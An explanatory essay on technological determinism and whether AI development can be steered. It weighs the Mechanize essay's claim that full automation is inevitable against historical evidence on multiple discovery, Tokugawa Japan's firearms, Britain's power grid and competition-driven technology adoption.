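# Technological determinism and AI governance: the claim that technology as a whole cannot be steered

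## What the claim says and where it comes from

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The idea dates to the nineteenth century, and people have drawn very different conclusions from it. One is that no person, state or alliance can set the direction of technology as a whole. If that is true, AI governance (the laws, treaties, standards and company policies with which governments and firms try to direct AI development) can change little beyond details and timing.

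*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay written for the website of the San Francisco AI start-up Mechanize, defends a strong version of that view. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not keep from the valley floor, and rejects the popular image of a ship's captain who chooses the destination. The essay argues in four steps. First, technology is discovered rather than designed, since each invention depends on earlier ones, so independent inventors and isolated civilisations keep arriving at the same things. Second, people do not control technology's path, because bans fail against any technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage. Third, full automation of human work is therefore inevitable, since a machine that replaces a worker will outcompete a machine that only helps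 one. Fourth, full automation is desirable for the wealth and medical cures it would bring, so people should hurry it along.

The authors had a commercial stake in the argument. Mechanize describes itself as a software company that builds simulated work tasks, such as debugging an application, and sells them to the leading AI laboratories, which use their models' grades on the tasks to train them. At its launch Mechanize said its aim was the "full automation of the economy", and Fortune reported that its website had measured the potential market by adding up human wages worldwide. The essay closes with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." In August 2026 Google was in talks to license the company's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed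 $1.5B deal* (2026), which cited Business Insider. By September Google had completed the hiring deal and Besiroglu had joined its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This stake doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the steps carefully, especially the claim that engineers' own refusal would change nothing.

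The judgement that automation is desirable is also separate from the rest, since a reader can accept that automation is coming and still dread it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply whose writer is also a technological determinist, gives determinism as the reason to worry about AI. It argues that citizens do not necessarily live well where governments no longer depend on them for valuable labour.

### Several views under one name

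People can hold the theory of technological determinism whether they welcome the outcome or fear it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, divides the theory into two assumptions. The first is that technology develops autonomously, by laws of its own that leave little or no room for human choice. The second is that its impact on society is deterministic. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, for example by thinking that the arrival of the steam engine was beyond anyone's control but that factory law, unions and taxes decided what it did to workers.

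In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses in which writers had used the term "technological determinism". In the normative sense, technology rules a society that has let efficiency and productivity replace political and ethical judgement. In the lawlike sense (Bimber's word is "nomological"), the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one course of development, and every society has to adapt to it whatever its culture. In the unintended-consequences sense, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or chose. Bimber thought that only the lawlike sense deserved the name, because people adopted norms of efficiency and could drop them, and because unforeseen effects are uncertain rather than determined.

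Whether technology can be steered depends on which sense of determinism is meant. If a society drifts because it has stopped asking what its machines are for, it can start asking again, and nothing shows that steering is impossible. If the trouble is unforeseen effects, people can push technology in any direction they like but will be wrong about where it ends up. Only the lawlike sense rules steering out altogether. Barnett and colleagues come close to the lawlike sense, without quite holding it, when they write that the course of civilisation is "predetermined by hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". Physical constraints are laws of nature, but economic incentives depend on property, markets, borders and rivalries, which people made and sometimes remake, so the argument depends mostly on whether those incentives are really unavoidable.

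The political scientist Allan Dafoe published a more sympathetic typology of technological determinism in 2015, and discussed its main parts again in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours while he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. The mildest idea in it is technological politics, which holds that people pursue political ends through what they build. His example is the long straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Technological momentum is the inertia of a system once it exists. For instance, a country that has spread its cities out for cars will struggle to give them dense, walkable centres. Dafoe also lists unintended consequences, following the political theorist Langdon Winner. He then adds a set of very long trends that he thinks historians have neglected, such as the growth in the energy that civilisations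 can use. To explain these trends he proposes a mechanism called military–economic adaptationism, in which military and economic competition selects the societies that adopt advantageous technology.

These ideas do not all support the same conclusion. Technological politics comes close to contradicting the claim that technology cannot be steered, since the boulevards were built for a purpose and achieved it. Momentum implies that early choices matter a great deal, which is an argument for steering soon, though Dafoe suspects that writers overstate how much early choices lock in later ones. His selection mechanism is the one that threatens efforts to steer technology, because under it a society can choose freely but then suffers for its choice.

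### What would have to be impossible

The technological system consists of all technologies together with the firms, states, skills and infrastructure that produce and depend on them. The impossibility claim is that no person, state or alliance can set the direction of that system as a whole. This is compatible with a government banning a pesticide, and with everyone who builds or buys a machine having some influence on the whole system. The term "alliance" is vague. It might mean any alliance that exists, any that is likely, or any conceivable one, including all the world's governments acting together. Showing that present alliances are too weak is useful, but it does not show that setting the system's direction is impossible.

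The claim can be true even if no single invention is inevitable. Suppose that a hundred dangerous technologies are within reach, and that governments have enough money, inspectors and political attention to hold back any five of them. Governments could hold back any particular technology by making it one of the five, but at least ninety-five would still arrive. If the missing five have tolerable substitutes, the world may look much the same whichever five governments pick. UMSL's *Technological Determinism*, a set of university course notes, attributes the same distinction to Winner, saying that individual developments are perhaps under control but innovation as a whole is not.

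A list of technologies that people stopped, or failed to stop, can neither refute nor establish the impossibility claim. Other evidence could still count heavily against it, such as a deliberate measure that changed the pressures on all developers at once, kept them changed, and brought the whole system to an outcome the measure's designers had chosen.

Technology could be impossible to steer even if its course were not fixed in advance, just as a ship without a rudder may end up anywhere. Barnett and colleagues go further than they need to when they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever it now chooses. The impossibility claim more or less follows if they are right, but it could still be true if they are wrong.

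Steering a technology means deliberately changing whether anyone builds it, when they build it, in what form and order, or who benefits from it. The claim that steering is impossible means something different in each case.

The claim is easiest to defend when it is about whether a technology is developed at all. Preventing a technology from existing means restraining every capable developer, everywhere, permanently, and a single exception is enough for the effort to fail. Barnett and colleagues write that forgoing a technology entirely "seems to be beyond our capabilities", but they limit this to technologies that offer large and rapid advantages.

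The essay concedes that the timing of a technology can change. The same passage says, "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and the stream in the essay's metaphor slows down at a barrier. This concession is hard to avoid, because the essay ends by asking readers to speed things up. If someone can bring a date forward by joining a company, then presumably the date can also be pushed back. The essay sets no limit on how far. Delays of two years and eighty years both count as "only" delays because the stream still reaches the valley floor, but people alive today would experience the longer one as a ban.

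The claim also covers the form technologies take and the order in which they arrive. The claim about form is that one design works so much better than the others that users will end up with it whatever the designers prefer. Barnett and colleagues reason this way when they call the choice between AI tools that assist workers and AI agents that replace them a false one. They accept variation in what they regard as detail, such as early writing appearing on clay in Mesopotamia and on papyrus in Egypt. Their claim about order is harder to defend once they have granted that technologies can be delayed. If a government can set one technology back by ten years and leave another alone, it can change which of the two comes first, unless the second needs the first. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which as far as he can see could have been invented before the car. "Roughly the same order" has to cover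 all such cases, and if it is read loosely enough to do so, it no longer rules out much that a regulator would want to do.

The remaining question is *who benefits*. Steering would be impossible here only if the technology itself determined who gains from it, regardless of the law on ownership, tax or access. This is van de Poel's assumption about impact, and the essay's account of simultaneous discovery does not support it. Two countries can use the same machine and divide the proceeds differently. Barnett and colleagues expect cures that extend billions of lives, but they do not explain how the cures will reach those people, and they allow that regulating a technology's use may be possible. Even if everything they say about *whether* is correct, most ordinary questions of AI policy could still be open.

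*Resisting Deterministic Thinking* expresses determinism as "if x, then y", meaning that outcomes have causes and human decisions can be among them. Fatalism is the stronger belief that y will happen whatever anyone does, with or without x.

### Where the idea comes from

Histories of determinism usually start with Karl Marx because of an 1847 sentence that pairs the hand-mill with the feudal lord and the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist. In *Technological or Media Determinism*, Chandler cites the line but doubts that isolated quotations make Marx a determinist. Bimber applied his own strict test and concluded that Marx was not one. In the early twentieth century, the American economist Thorstein Veblen, whom later writers often credit with coining the term "technological determinism", argued that working with machines changes people's habits of thought.

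The best-known writers of the following decades were mostly pessimists. The American critic Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine" as something that people had come to serve. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, the pursuit of efficiency in every field, which he thought had begun to make people's choices for them. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner described societies adapting to a drift that nobody directs. Scholars dispute how far any of them held the doctrine. Dafoe remembers Winner as a prominent proponent of the autonomy of technology, but Van de Poel reads Winner as attributing the appearance of autonomy to a mistaken idea of technology. *Machinations on Politics and Technology*, a review essay, cautions that neither Mumford nor Ellul was a determinist in any straightforward way.

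From about the 1980s, a new generation of sociologists and historians turned against this way of writing. They founded social constructivism, which explains technologies by the choices, interests and conflicts of the groups that made them, and they preferred to study individual technologies, such as the bicycle or a power grid. They largely won the argument within universities. Dafoe wanted to explain long-run trends when he began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for this work. He recalls hearing that determinism was a "critic's term", a straw man that no serious person defended. Outside universities, people continued to defend it. Van de Poel lists the stock phrases: progress is inevitable, someone will use the technology anyway, the genie is out of the bottle. He found it hard to name a living philosopher who combined determinism with optimism about the result. Barnett and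 colleagues, who are not academic philosophers, publicly hold both views.

AI has made technological determinism a respectable subject again. Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, connects it with lock-in, the ability of a small group of actors to force later generations onto a particular technological path. He argues that digital machines make this easier because copying them costs almost nothing. On his account, an earlier group chooses the path that binds later generations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody ever steers technology. In the same month as the Mechanize essay, the American senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture entitled "AI could wipe out the working class". Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses the lecture as part of the debate over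 technological determinism, though Sanders never uses the term.

Luke Drago, who also runs an AI start-up, replied directly to Barnett and colleagues within weeks. In *Technocalvinism*, he rejects only "total" technological determinism and puts his hopes in differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The disagreement is therefore about the order in which technologies are built, since such a policy can succeed even if all of them eventually get built.

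## The argument that the order of invention is fixed

Drago's plan to build protective technologies first would fail if nobody could change the order in which inventions arrive. Barnett and colleagues hold that nobody can. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, somebody makes the next one soon afterwards.
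3. Societies with no contact end up with the same inventions.
4. People's choices therefore cannot change the path.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, since nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. For the second, the essay relies on multiple discovery, in which people independently invent or discover the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April.

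The essay also gives an example from AI. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues support the third premise by comparing the Aztecs with the Spaniards who arrived in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues liken this to the eyes of squid and vertebrates, which evolved separately but both work much like a camera. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

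Dafoe told 80,000 Hours why the timing of AI breakthroughs might be especially constrained. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, long before compute was cheap enough to make the method very useful. If they had missed the idea, cheap compute would have let any doctoral student experiment until one of them found it. A breakthrough therefore probably comes soon after the compute it needs becomes affordable.

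This explanation suits ideas that one person can test on a modest budget. It fits GPT-4 less well, because only a few organisations could pay for such a model. Drago points to several decisions that preceded it. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return, and it later released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. If Dafoe is right about cheap compute, "decades" is probably an overestimate. But the two-year gap before GPT-4 comes from a world where people had already made those choices, so it can't show how long the gap would have been without them.

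### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The academic version of the argument is much older. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his account, a society moves from the hand-mill to the steam-mill, then to hydroelectric plants and nuclear power, and it cannot skip a stage.

He offered three pieces of evidence. He took multiple discovery as a sign that inventors work along a well-defined frontier of knowledge. He also saw few sudden leaps in the record. For example, nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he thought many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology could do twenty-five or even fifty years ahead, which would make little sense if inventions arrived at random.

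Heilbroner then gave two causes for the sequence. One is the stock of knowledge, since people can hardly build what nobody understands. The other is material competence. Hero of Alexandria described a steam device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, and in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Many other industries also have to change before a new machine is worth having, and that takes specialised firms and accumulated capital. The point about material competence is the most useful part of his case, because it explains how an idea can go unused for centuries.

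Heilbroner claimed much less than Barnett and colleagues do. He called his evidence suggestive, and he warned that it is easy to look at the order in which things happened and declare it necessary. He also accepted that the rewards a society offers influence whether technology advances in war, farming or industry. His example is the system of interchangeable parts, which appeared in France and then independently in England but did not become established in either country. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support for it, expensive labour and no guild traditions.

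One of Heilbroner's footnotes complicates the later essay's argument. It quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign that inventions have common causes, which seems right. The clusters also show that a problem can have many solutions, though perhaps only a few of the 21 worked well.

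### What multiple discoveries can prove

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later concluded that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Barnett and colleagues quote him in support. But a list of multiple discoveries leaves out those made by only one person, and nobody can list the discoveries that were never made.

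The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model in which chance alone produces multiples. It uses the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how often something happens when there are many opportunities and each has a small probability:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

Here k is the number of times people independently make a given discovery in some period, P(k) is the probability of that number, μ is the average of k across possible discoveries, and e is about 2.718.

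Suppose that 1,000 successes are scattered at random among 1,000 possible discoveries, so that μ, the average number of successes per discovery, is 1. The probability that nobody makes a given discovery is e^(−1), or about 37%, and the probability that exactly one person makes it is the same. About 368 discoveries therefore go unmade, 368 have one discoverer and 264 have two or more. Those 264 account for 632 of the 1,000 successes, so most discoverers would have a rival. Someone in that world might easily conclude that discoveries are inevitable, although more than a third of them were never made.

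The result depends heavily on the average:

| Average per possible discovery (μ) | Not made | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 95% |

If people miss only 1% of possible discoveries in the period, then μ, the mean number of discoverers per possible discovery, is about 4.6, and only one in twenty of the discoveries they make would have a single discoverer. A scarcity of single-discoverer discoveries would therefore be much better evidence of inevitability than frequent multiple discoveries, which are weak evidence.

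The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarises two tests of the chance model in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his own publications. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all of the variation in how many multiples had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on, in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail altogether and that technical advance is largely indeterminate. In 1979 he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found that chance explained the patterns best, followed by the zeitgeist theory, which holds that the intellectual climate of a period produces its discoveries.

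Simonton's results are not conclusive. He also found that the lists may badly undercount multiples, especially those with few discoverers, which helps the determinists' case. He inferred the share of failures from the shape of the curve, since nobody can observe a discovery that never happened. That share also depends on the length of the period. If μ is 1 for a decade and the rate stays the same, it is 5 for half a century, and the share of discoveries still unmade falls from 37% to less than 1%. The model therefore counts against the premise that invention follows *soon* after its prerequisites, but not against the belief that somebody eventually makes the invention.

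*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) reaches a conclusion closer to Merton's from a larger search. Merton had 264 cases, and Simonton spent a decade collecting 1,434 by hand. The newer study looked for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations, and used a language model to identify 624 multiple breakthroughs published between 1900 and 2020. It found that the number of discoverers follows a power law, with a few discoveries attracting very many people, and that multiples are not independent events. The study treats this as support for inevitability. But it counts papers as "multiples" if they build on the same idea to address similar problems, which is a looser standard than two people making the same invention. And if discoverers influence one another, some might not have made the discovery without the others.

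Simultaneous discoveries are also hard to count. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), which searches citation data for matching papers, classed 64 of 80 annotated papers as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, however, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

### Big ideas and small ones

Surveys and databases that include discoveries made only once show much lower rates of independent discovery than the famous lists suggest. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of them. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Assuming that the average project was half finished, Clancy estimates the risk of being beaten at about 2.5% per project. Structural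 biology has better records because laboratories deposit the protein structures they work out in a shared database before publication. More than one team had worked on the same structure, or a closely related one, in 2.9% of cases. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of patents.

Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance each year of publishing the idea, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, and Clancy admits that it might rise as related knowledge grows, or fall as researchers move on to other topics.

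The yearly chance of discovery is also much higher for ideas that look important beforehand. The most popular group of proteins in the database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance for such an idea is 10%, its chance of staying undiscovered for twenty years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but its branches and twigs are not. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

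Many people are pursuing general-purpose AI, so this evidence supports Barnett and colleagues' view that someone will build it. It gives much weaker support to their claim that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same way. By the same reasoning, a safety technique that only a handful of researchers are looking for could remain undiscovered for a long time.

Wars provide a rough test of what happens when researchers lose contact. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which found that the share of scientists' citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85% after war broke out. The topics of papers on the two sides drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians also developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when a Soviet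 colleague helped him with it. These communities diverged even though they started from the same knowledge and had every reason to look for important results. It is less certain how much they missed, because the total output of papers and the citations to them did not change much when Soviet mathematics became easily available.

### Societies that did not converge

The resemblance between the Aztecs and the Spaniards is striking, but a list of similarities can't show how similar two societies were, because it leaves out the differences. The Spaniards had steel weapons and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had neither. The comparison is also hard to repeat. Egypt and Mesopotamia, for example, traded with each other, so their inventions are weaker evidence of independent convergence than those of Mexico and Spain.

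Drago disputes the example of the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the things that separate civilisations each developed. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long but had no vehicles to use on it. The usual explanation is that the region lacked suitable draught animals. Drago replies that handcarts and wheelbarrows need no animals, and that the Incas had llamas but chose to use them as pack animals. The llamas are a doubtful example, since pack animals suit steep mountain paths better than carts do. But if local conditions do explain the missing wheel, the efficient way to move goods differed from place to place, and societies had no reason to converge on one.

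Technologies can also disappear. The Greeks built a geared computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and according to Drago, nobody made anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. He also says builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia.

A determinist can answer that gears and good concrete eventually came back, and that cars now fill Mexico City. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since any missing technology can count as one that hasn't arrived yet. He adds that wheels reached Mexico from outside, which shows that technologies spread, not that Mexicans would have developed carts themselves. The objection works against the loosest version of the theory. But Barnett and colleagues also make a testable claim, that technologies routinely emerge *soon* after they become possible, and a gap of some 1,500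 years is evidence against it. To defend it, they would have to say that something else was missing, such as demand or skilled workshops. That may well be true, but the more prerequisites they add, the more the list includes things that people can change.

The same invention can have different effects in different places, as movable type did in China and Europe. A Chinese craftsman made movable type in the eleventh century, about four hundred years before Johannes Gutenberg. Chinese printers needed thousands of characters, which made sets of type expensive, while European printers needed only a small set of letters. Movable type spread quickly in Europe and changed religion, science and politics there. This difference is evidence against a fixed path, but not evidence that anyone was steering, since nobody had designed either script with printing in mind.

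### Decisive moments

Another objection to convergence is that a few moments, and a few people in them, have far more influence than the rest. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system malfunctioned and reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not report an attack to his superiors. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that was under attack with depth charges. If either man had decided differently, a nuclear war might have followed, though others would also have had decisions to make. According to this argument, such small differences occur throughout history and their effects compound, so possible histories diverge over time.

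Modern science itself may have depended on peculiarities of European history. If it did, the whole sequence of industrial inventions could have begun centuries later. Heilbroner noted that some societies invent and others do not, and that classical China had great technical expertise but neglected to apply it to production. He admitted that scholars knew very little about why.

Determinists reply that such contingencies affect when technologies arrive, but not which ones eventually do. People have lasting needs, and a technology that meets a need better will eventually replace one that meets it worse. On this view, movable type was bound to give way to digital text, which handles thousands of Chinese characters as easily as the Latin alphabet. Cornelis Drebbel demonstrated a submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for more than 150 years because the technology to make it useful did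 not yet exist. Determinists expect full automation to arrive sooner or later too, unless a catastrophe destroys civilisation or returns it to the Stone Age.

That exception is large, since Petrov and Arkhipov may have prevented a catastrophe of that kind. Their decisions could have determined whether there was any later technology at all.

Even so, neither man was choosing a direction for technology. Petrov had minutes to interpret a faulty signal, and Arkhipov was trying to avoid starting a war. If history depends on accidents like these, it is less predictable than Barnett and colleagues believe, but it may be no easier to control.

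### What the prerequisites leave open

The first premise is true, but it fixes less of the order than it seems to. If two inventions depend on a third and neither depends on the other, either can come first. Ten inventions that share the same prerequisites and do not depend on each other can arrive in 10!, or 3,628,800, different orders. If one of the ten must come before a particular other one, half of those orders remain. Real inventions depend on each other more than these ten do, and many of the possible orders would make no practical difference, but some would matter a great deal. Drago notes that cyberattack and cyberdefence both require computer networks, but he sees no reason in principle why the tools for attack have to come first.

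Prerequisites limit how early an invention can appear more firmly than how late. Nobody could have trained GPT-4 in 1990 at any price. Once an invention is possible, how long it takes to appear depends on how many people are looking for it and how well they are equipped, and governments and firms influence both when they decide what to fund. Policy therefore partly determines μ in the Poisson model. If a research programme raised μ from 0.1 to 1 for some neglected group of protective technologies, the share left undiscovered in the period would fall from 90% to 37%.

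Lowering μ for a dangerous technology is harder when every developer expects to gain from it and fears that a rival will develop it first. That fear comes from competition rather than from prerequisites, so if the path is fixed, it is because competition leaves developers no acceptable alternative.

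## The argument that competition forces adoption

Military–economic adaptationism is Dafoe's explanation of why developers might have no acceptable alternative. Critics of determinism used to say that technology forces nobody to do anything and merely opens a door. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he agrees about the door, but that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His argument has four steps:

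1. A new technology makes something possible, and every group is free to ignore it.
2. One group adopts it and gains an advantage over the others in war or trade.
3. That group wins land, customers or capital from the groups that did without.
4. The remaining groups adopt the technology as well, or go on losing resources to those that have it.

Nobody has to want this outcome. One group that wants change is enough to start the process, even if all the others would prefer the world as it was. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, makes a similar argument within Marx's theory of history, but he claims only that better technology makes a society more likely to survive. That version is easier to defend, since a backward state can survive for a long time through luck or distance from its rivals.

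Dafoe treats competition as one of several layers of selection. What two people build in an afternoon depends mostly on their own ideas, but for it to spread everywhere, they need money and must not face too much opposition from other groups. Psychology and culture therefore operate within limits set by economic and military competition. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe placed the natural environment above all of these, because a society can withstand every rival and still fail to sustain itself in its environment.

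Dafoe thinks the layers explain why scholars disagree about determinism. Historians who study individual decisions see people arguing and choosing, and they rarely see a war, though wars are common over thousands of years. He compares scholars of long trends to someone who notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead but can't explain how the Moon could move it. He proposes competition as the missing mechanism.

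A government may also change its policy before any rival defeats it. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than building one plane after another to see which ones crash. Similarly, a government can imagine what a better-armed neighbour would do and rearm in advance.

Competition can also undo people's efforts. Dafoe argues that a push in one direction may meet an equal push back, so history is not simply the sum of what everyone tries to do. If a country gives up a profitable technology, for example, its rivals can get customers and skilled workers more easily, so they have more reason to use it. Dafoe's own example is that the German and Japanese economies returned to their prewar paths within a decade of the Second World War. That is weak evidence about steering, since people in both countries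 were trying to recover. Steering would be impossible only if the pushback cancelled every effort, and Dafoe says that the pushback may be weaker than the push and that the system sometimes amplifies an effort.

### Japan's guns

Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately given up a military advantage and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. In his account, the shogunate gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them to stop making firearms, until the skill was lost. Japan then had little to do with the outside world for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships that could travel against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would return in a year with more ships. Fifteen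 years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged from the Meiji Restoration of 1868 set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan could maintain its policy only as long as the West did not decide to overrule it.

The story about the guns became famous through *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Kirkus Reviews called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin concluded that people can control technology, nearly the opposite of the lesson Dafoe drew. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal country at peace could prove so much.

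Historians of Japan have since rejected much of the story. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their findings. The order of 1588 that supposedly disarmed commoners mainly regulated who could carry swords, a mark of warrior status. Villagers kept guns for hunting and pest control. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain they had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain they had more than 1,000 in 1687, when the warriors there had 200. After a rebellion in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back.

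The shogunate did restrict guns, though. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text, describes tight limits on making and owning them. In partial defence of Perrin, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns in the seventeenth century, and that peace had not simply made them irrelevant. Manufacture probably did not end completely, because according to MLIT gunsmiths went on supplying the shogunate.

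Dafoe is therefore wrong that Japan lost the technology. His larger argument can still hold, because Perry's advantage came from steamships and modern naval guns, which Japan had never had. But Japan now looks more like a country that fell behind because it stopped improving its weapons than one that suffered for renouncing a weapon. The pressure to adopt better guns also depended on geography and politics. More than two centuries passed before anyone exploited Japan's weakness. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that this was possible only because Japan is an island, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have feared invasion much sooner. The shogunate had also defeated its rivals at home, so the lords with the most reason to rearm all answered to one government.

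Enomoto's article also describes a restraint that Perrin missed. For most of the period, lords and villagers both had guns but informally understood that neither would use them against the other. Villagers took guns to protests but fired them only as signals. Lords mostly held their fire too, partly because the shogunate punished offenders and partly because they feared losing their legitimacy. The rebellion of 1637–38 was a rare exception.

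### Britain's electricity grid

Dafoe takes a second example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power. Britain's early power stations were small and local, and Hughes argued that this suited the country's idea of democracy, because towns controlled their own supply. A connected system was cheaper, but Britain put up with the extra cost until a war made it excessive, and then built a national grid.

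In the interview, Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, which is too late. In 1926 Parliament set up the board that built the grid, which was operating by the mid-1930s. The First World War fits his account better, since arms factories needed large, reliable supplies of power.

The example is good evidence that a preference can become too expensive to keep, but weaker evidence that competition forces a country to give it up. Britain faced no military threat over its power stations, and Parliament acted in peacetime. Parliament also put the grid under a public board, while private companies ran most of the connected systems in the United States. Cost pushed both countries towards larger networks but did not determine who would own them.

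### Two centuries of adoption

A few cases can't show how common or how strong this pressure is. In *Technological Change and the International System*, the political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad looked for it in two centuries of records. They observe that new technology hurts established industries, which lobby governments to block it. A government that fears other states has more reason to resist this lobbying than one that feels secure. Milner and Solstad therefore expected technology to spread faster when power is more evenly distributed among states, because evenly matched states are more likely to challenge each other.

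Their data cover twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measure the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person. They stop counting a technology once its use in the leading country begins to fall, so that a country that sends fewer telegrams after the telephone arrives does not appear to be falling behind.

They measure how concentrated power is with a standard index:

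C = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and πᵢ is the share of the world's power resources that state i holds. That share is the average of the state's shares of total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. C is 0 if all states hold equal shares and 1 if one state holds everything. In practice it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

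The main regression uses 82,567 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year. When C falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in the use of a technology rises from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, an increase of about 31%. This effect is larger than that of a civil war, an interstate war or a similar-sized change towards democracy. When Milner and Solstad averaged all countries and technologies into one figure per year, C alone accounted for about 40% of the variation. Past changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

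The military part of the explanation has some support too. Milner and Solstad assumed that televisions and cash machines do little to help a country resist a foreign challenge. When they excluded those two technologies from the analysis, the effect grew by about 20%.

They also examined Sweden's first railways. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had spent more than 25 years rejecting proposals for state funding, and attempts to build with private money had failed. Opponents warned, among other things, that railways would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out. The fighting was more than a thousand miles away and nobody had attacked Sweden, but parliament soon voted for large public investment. One leading supporter compared railways to fortifications. The first lines opened later that decade.

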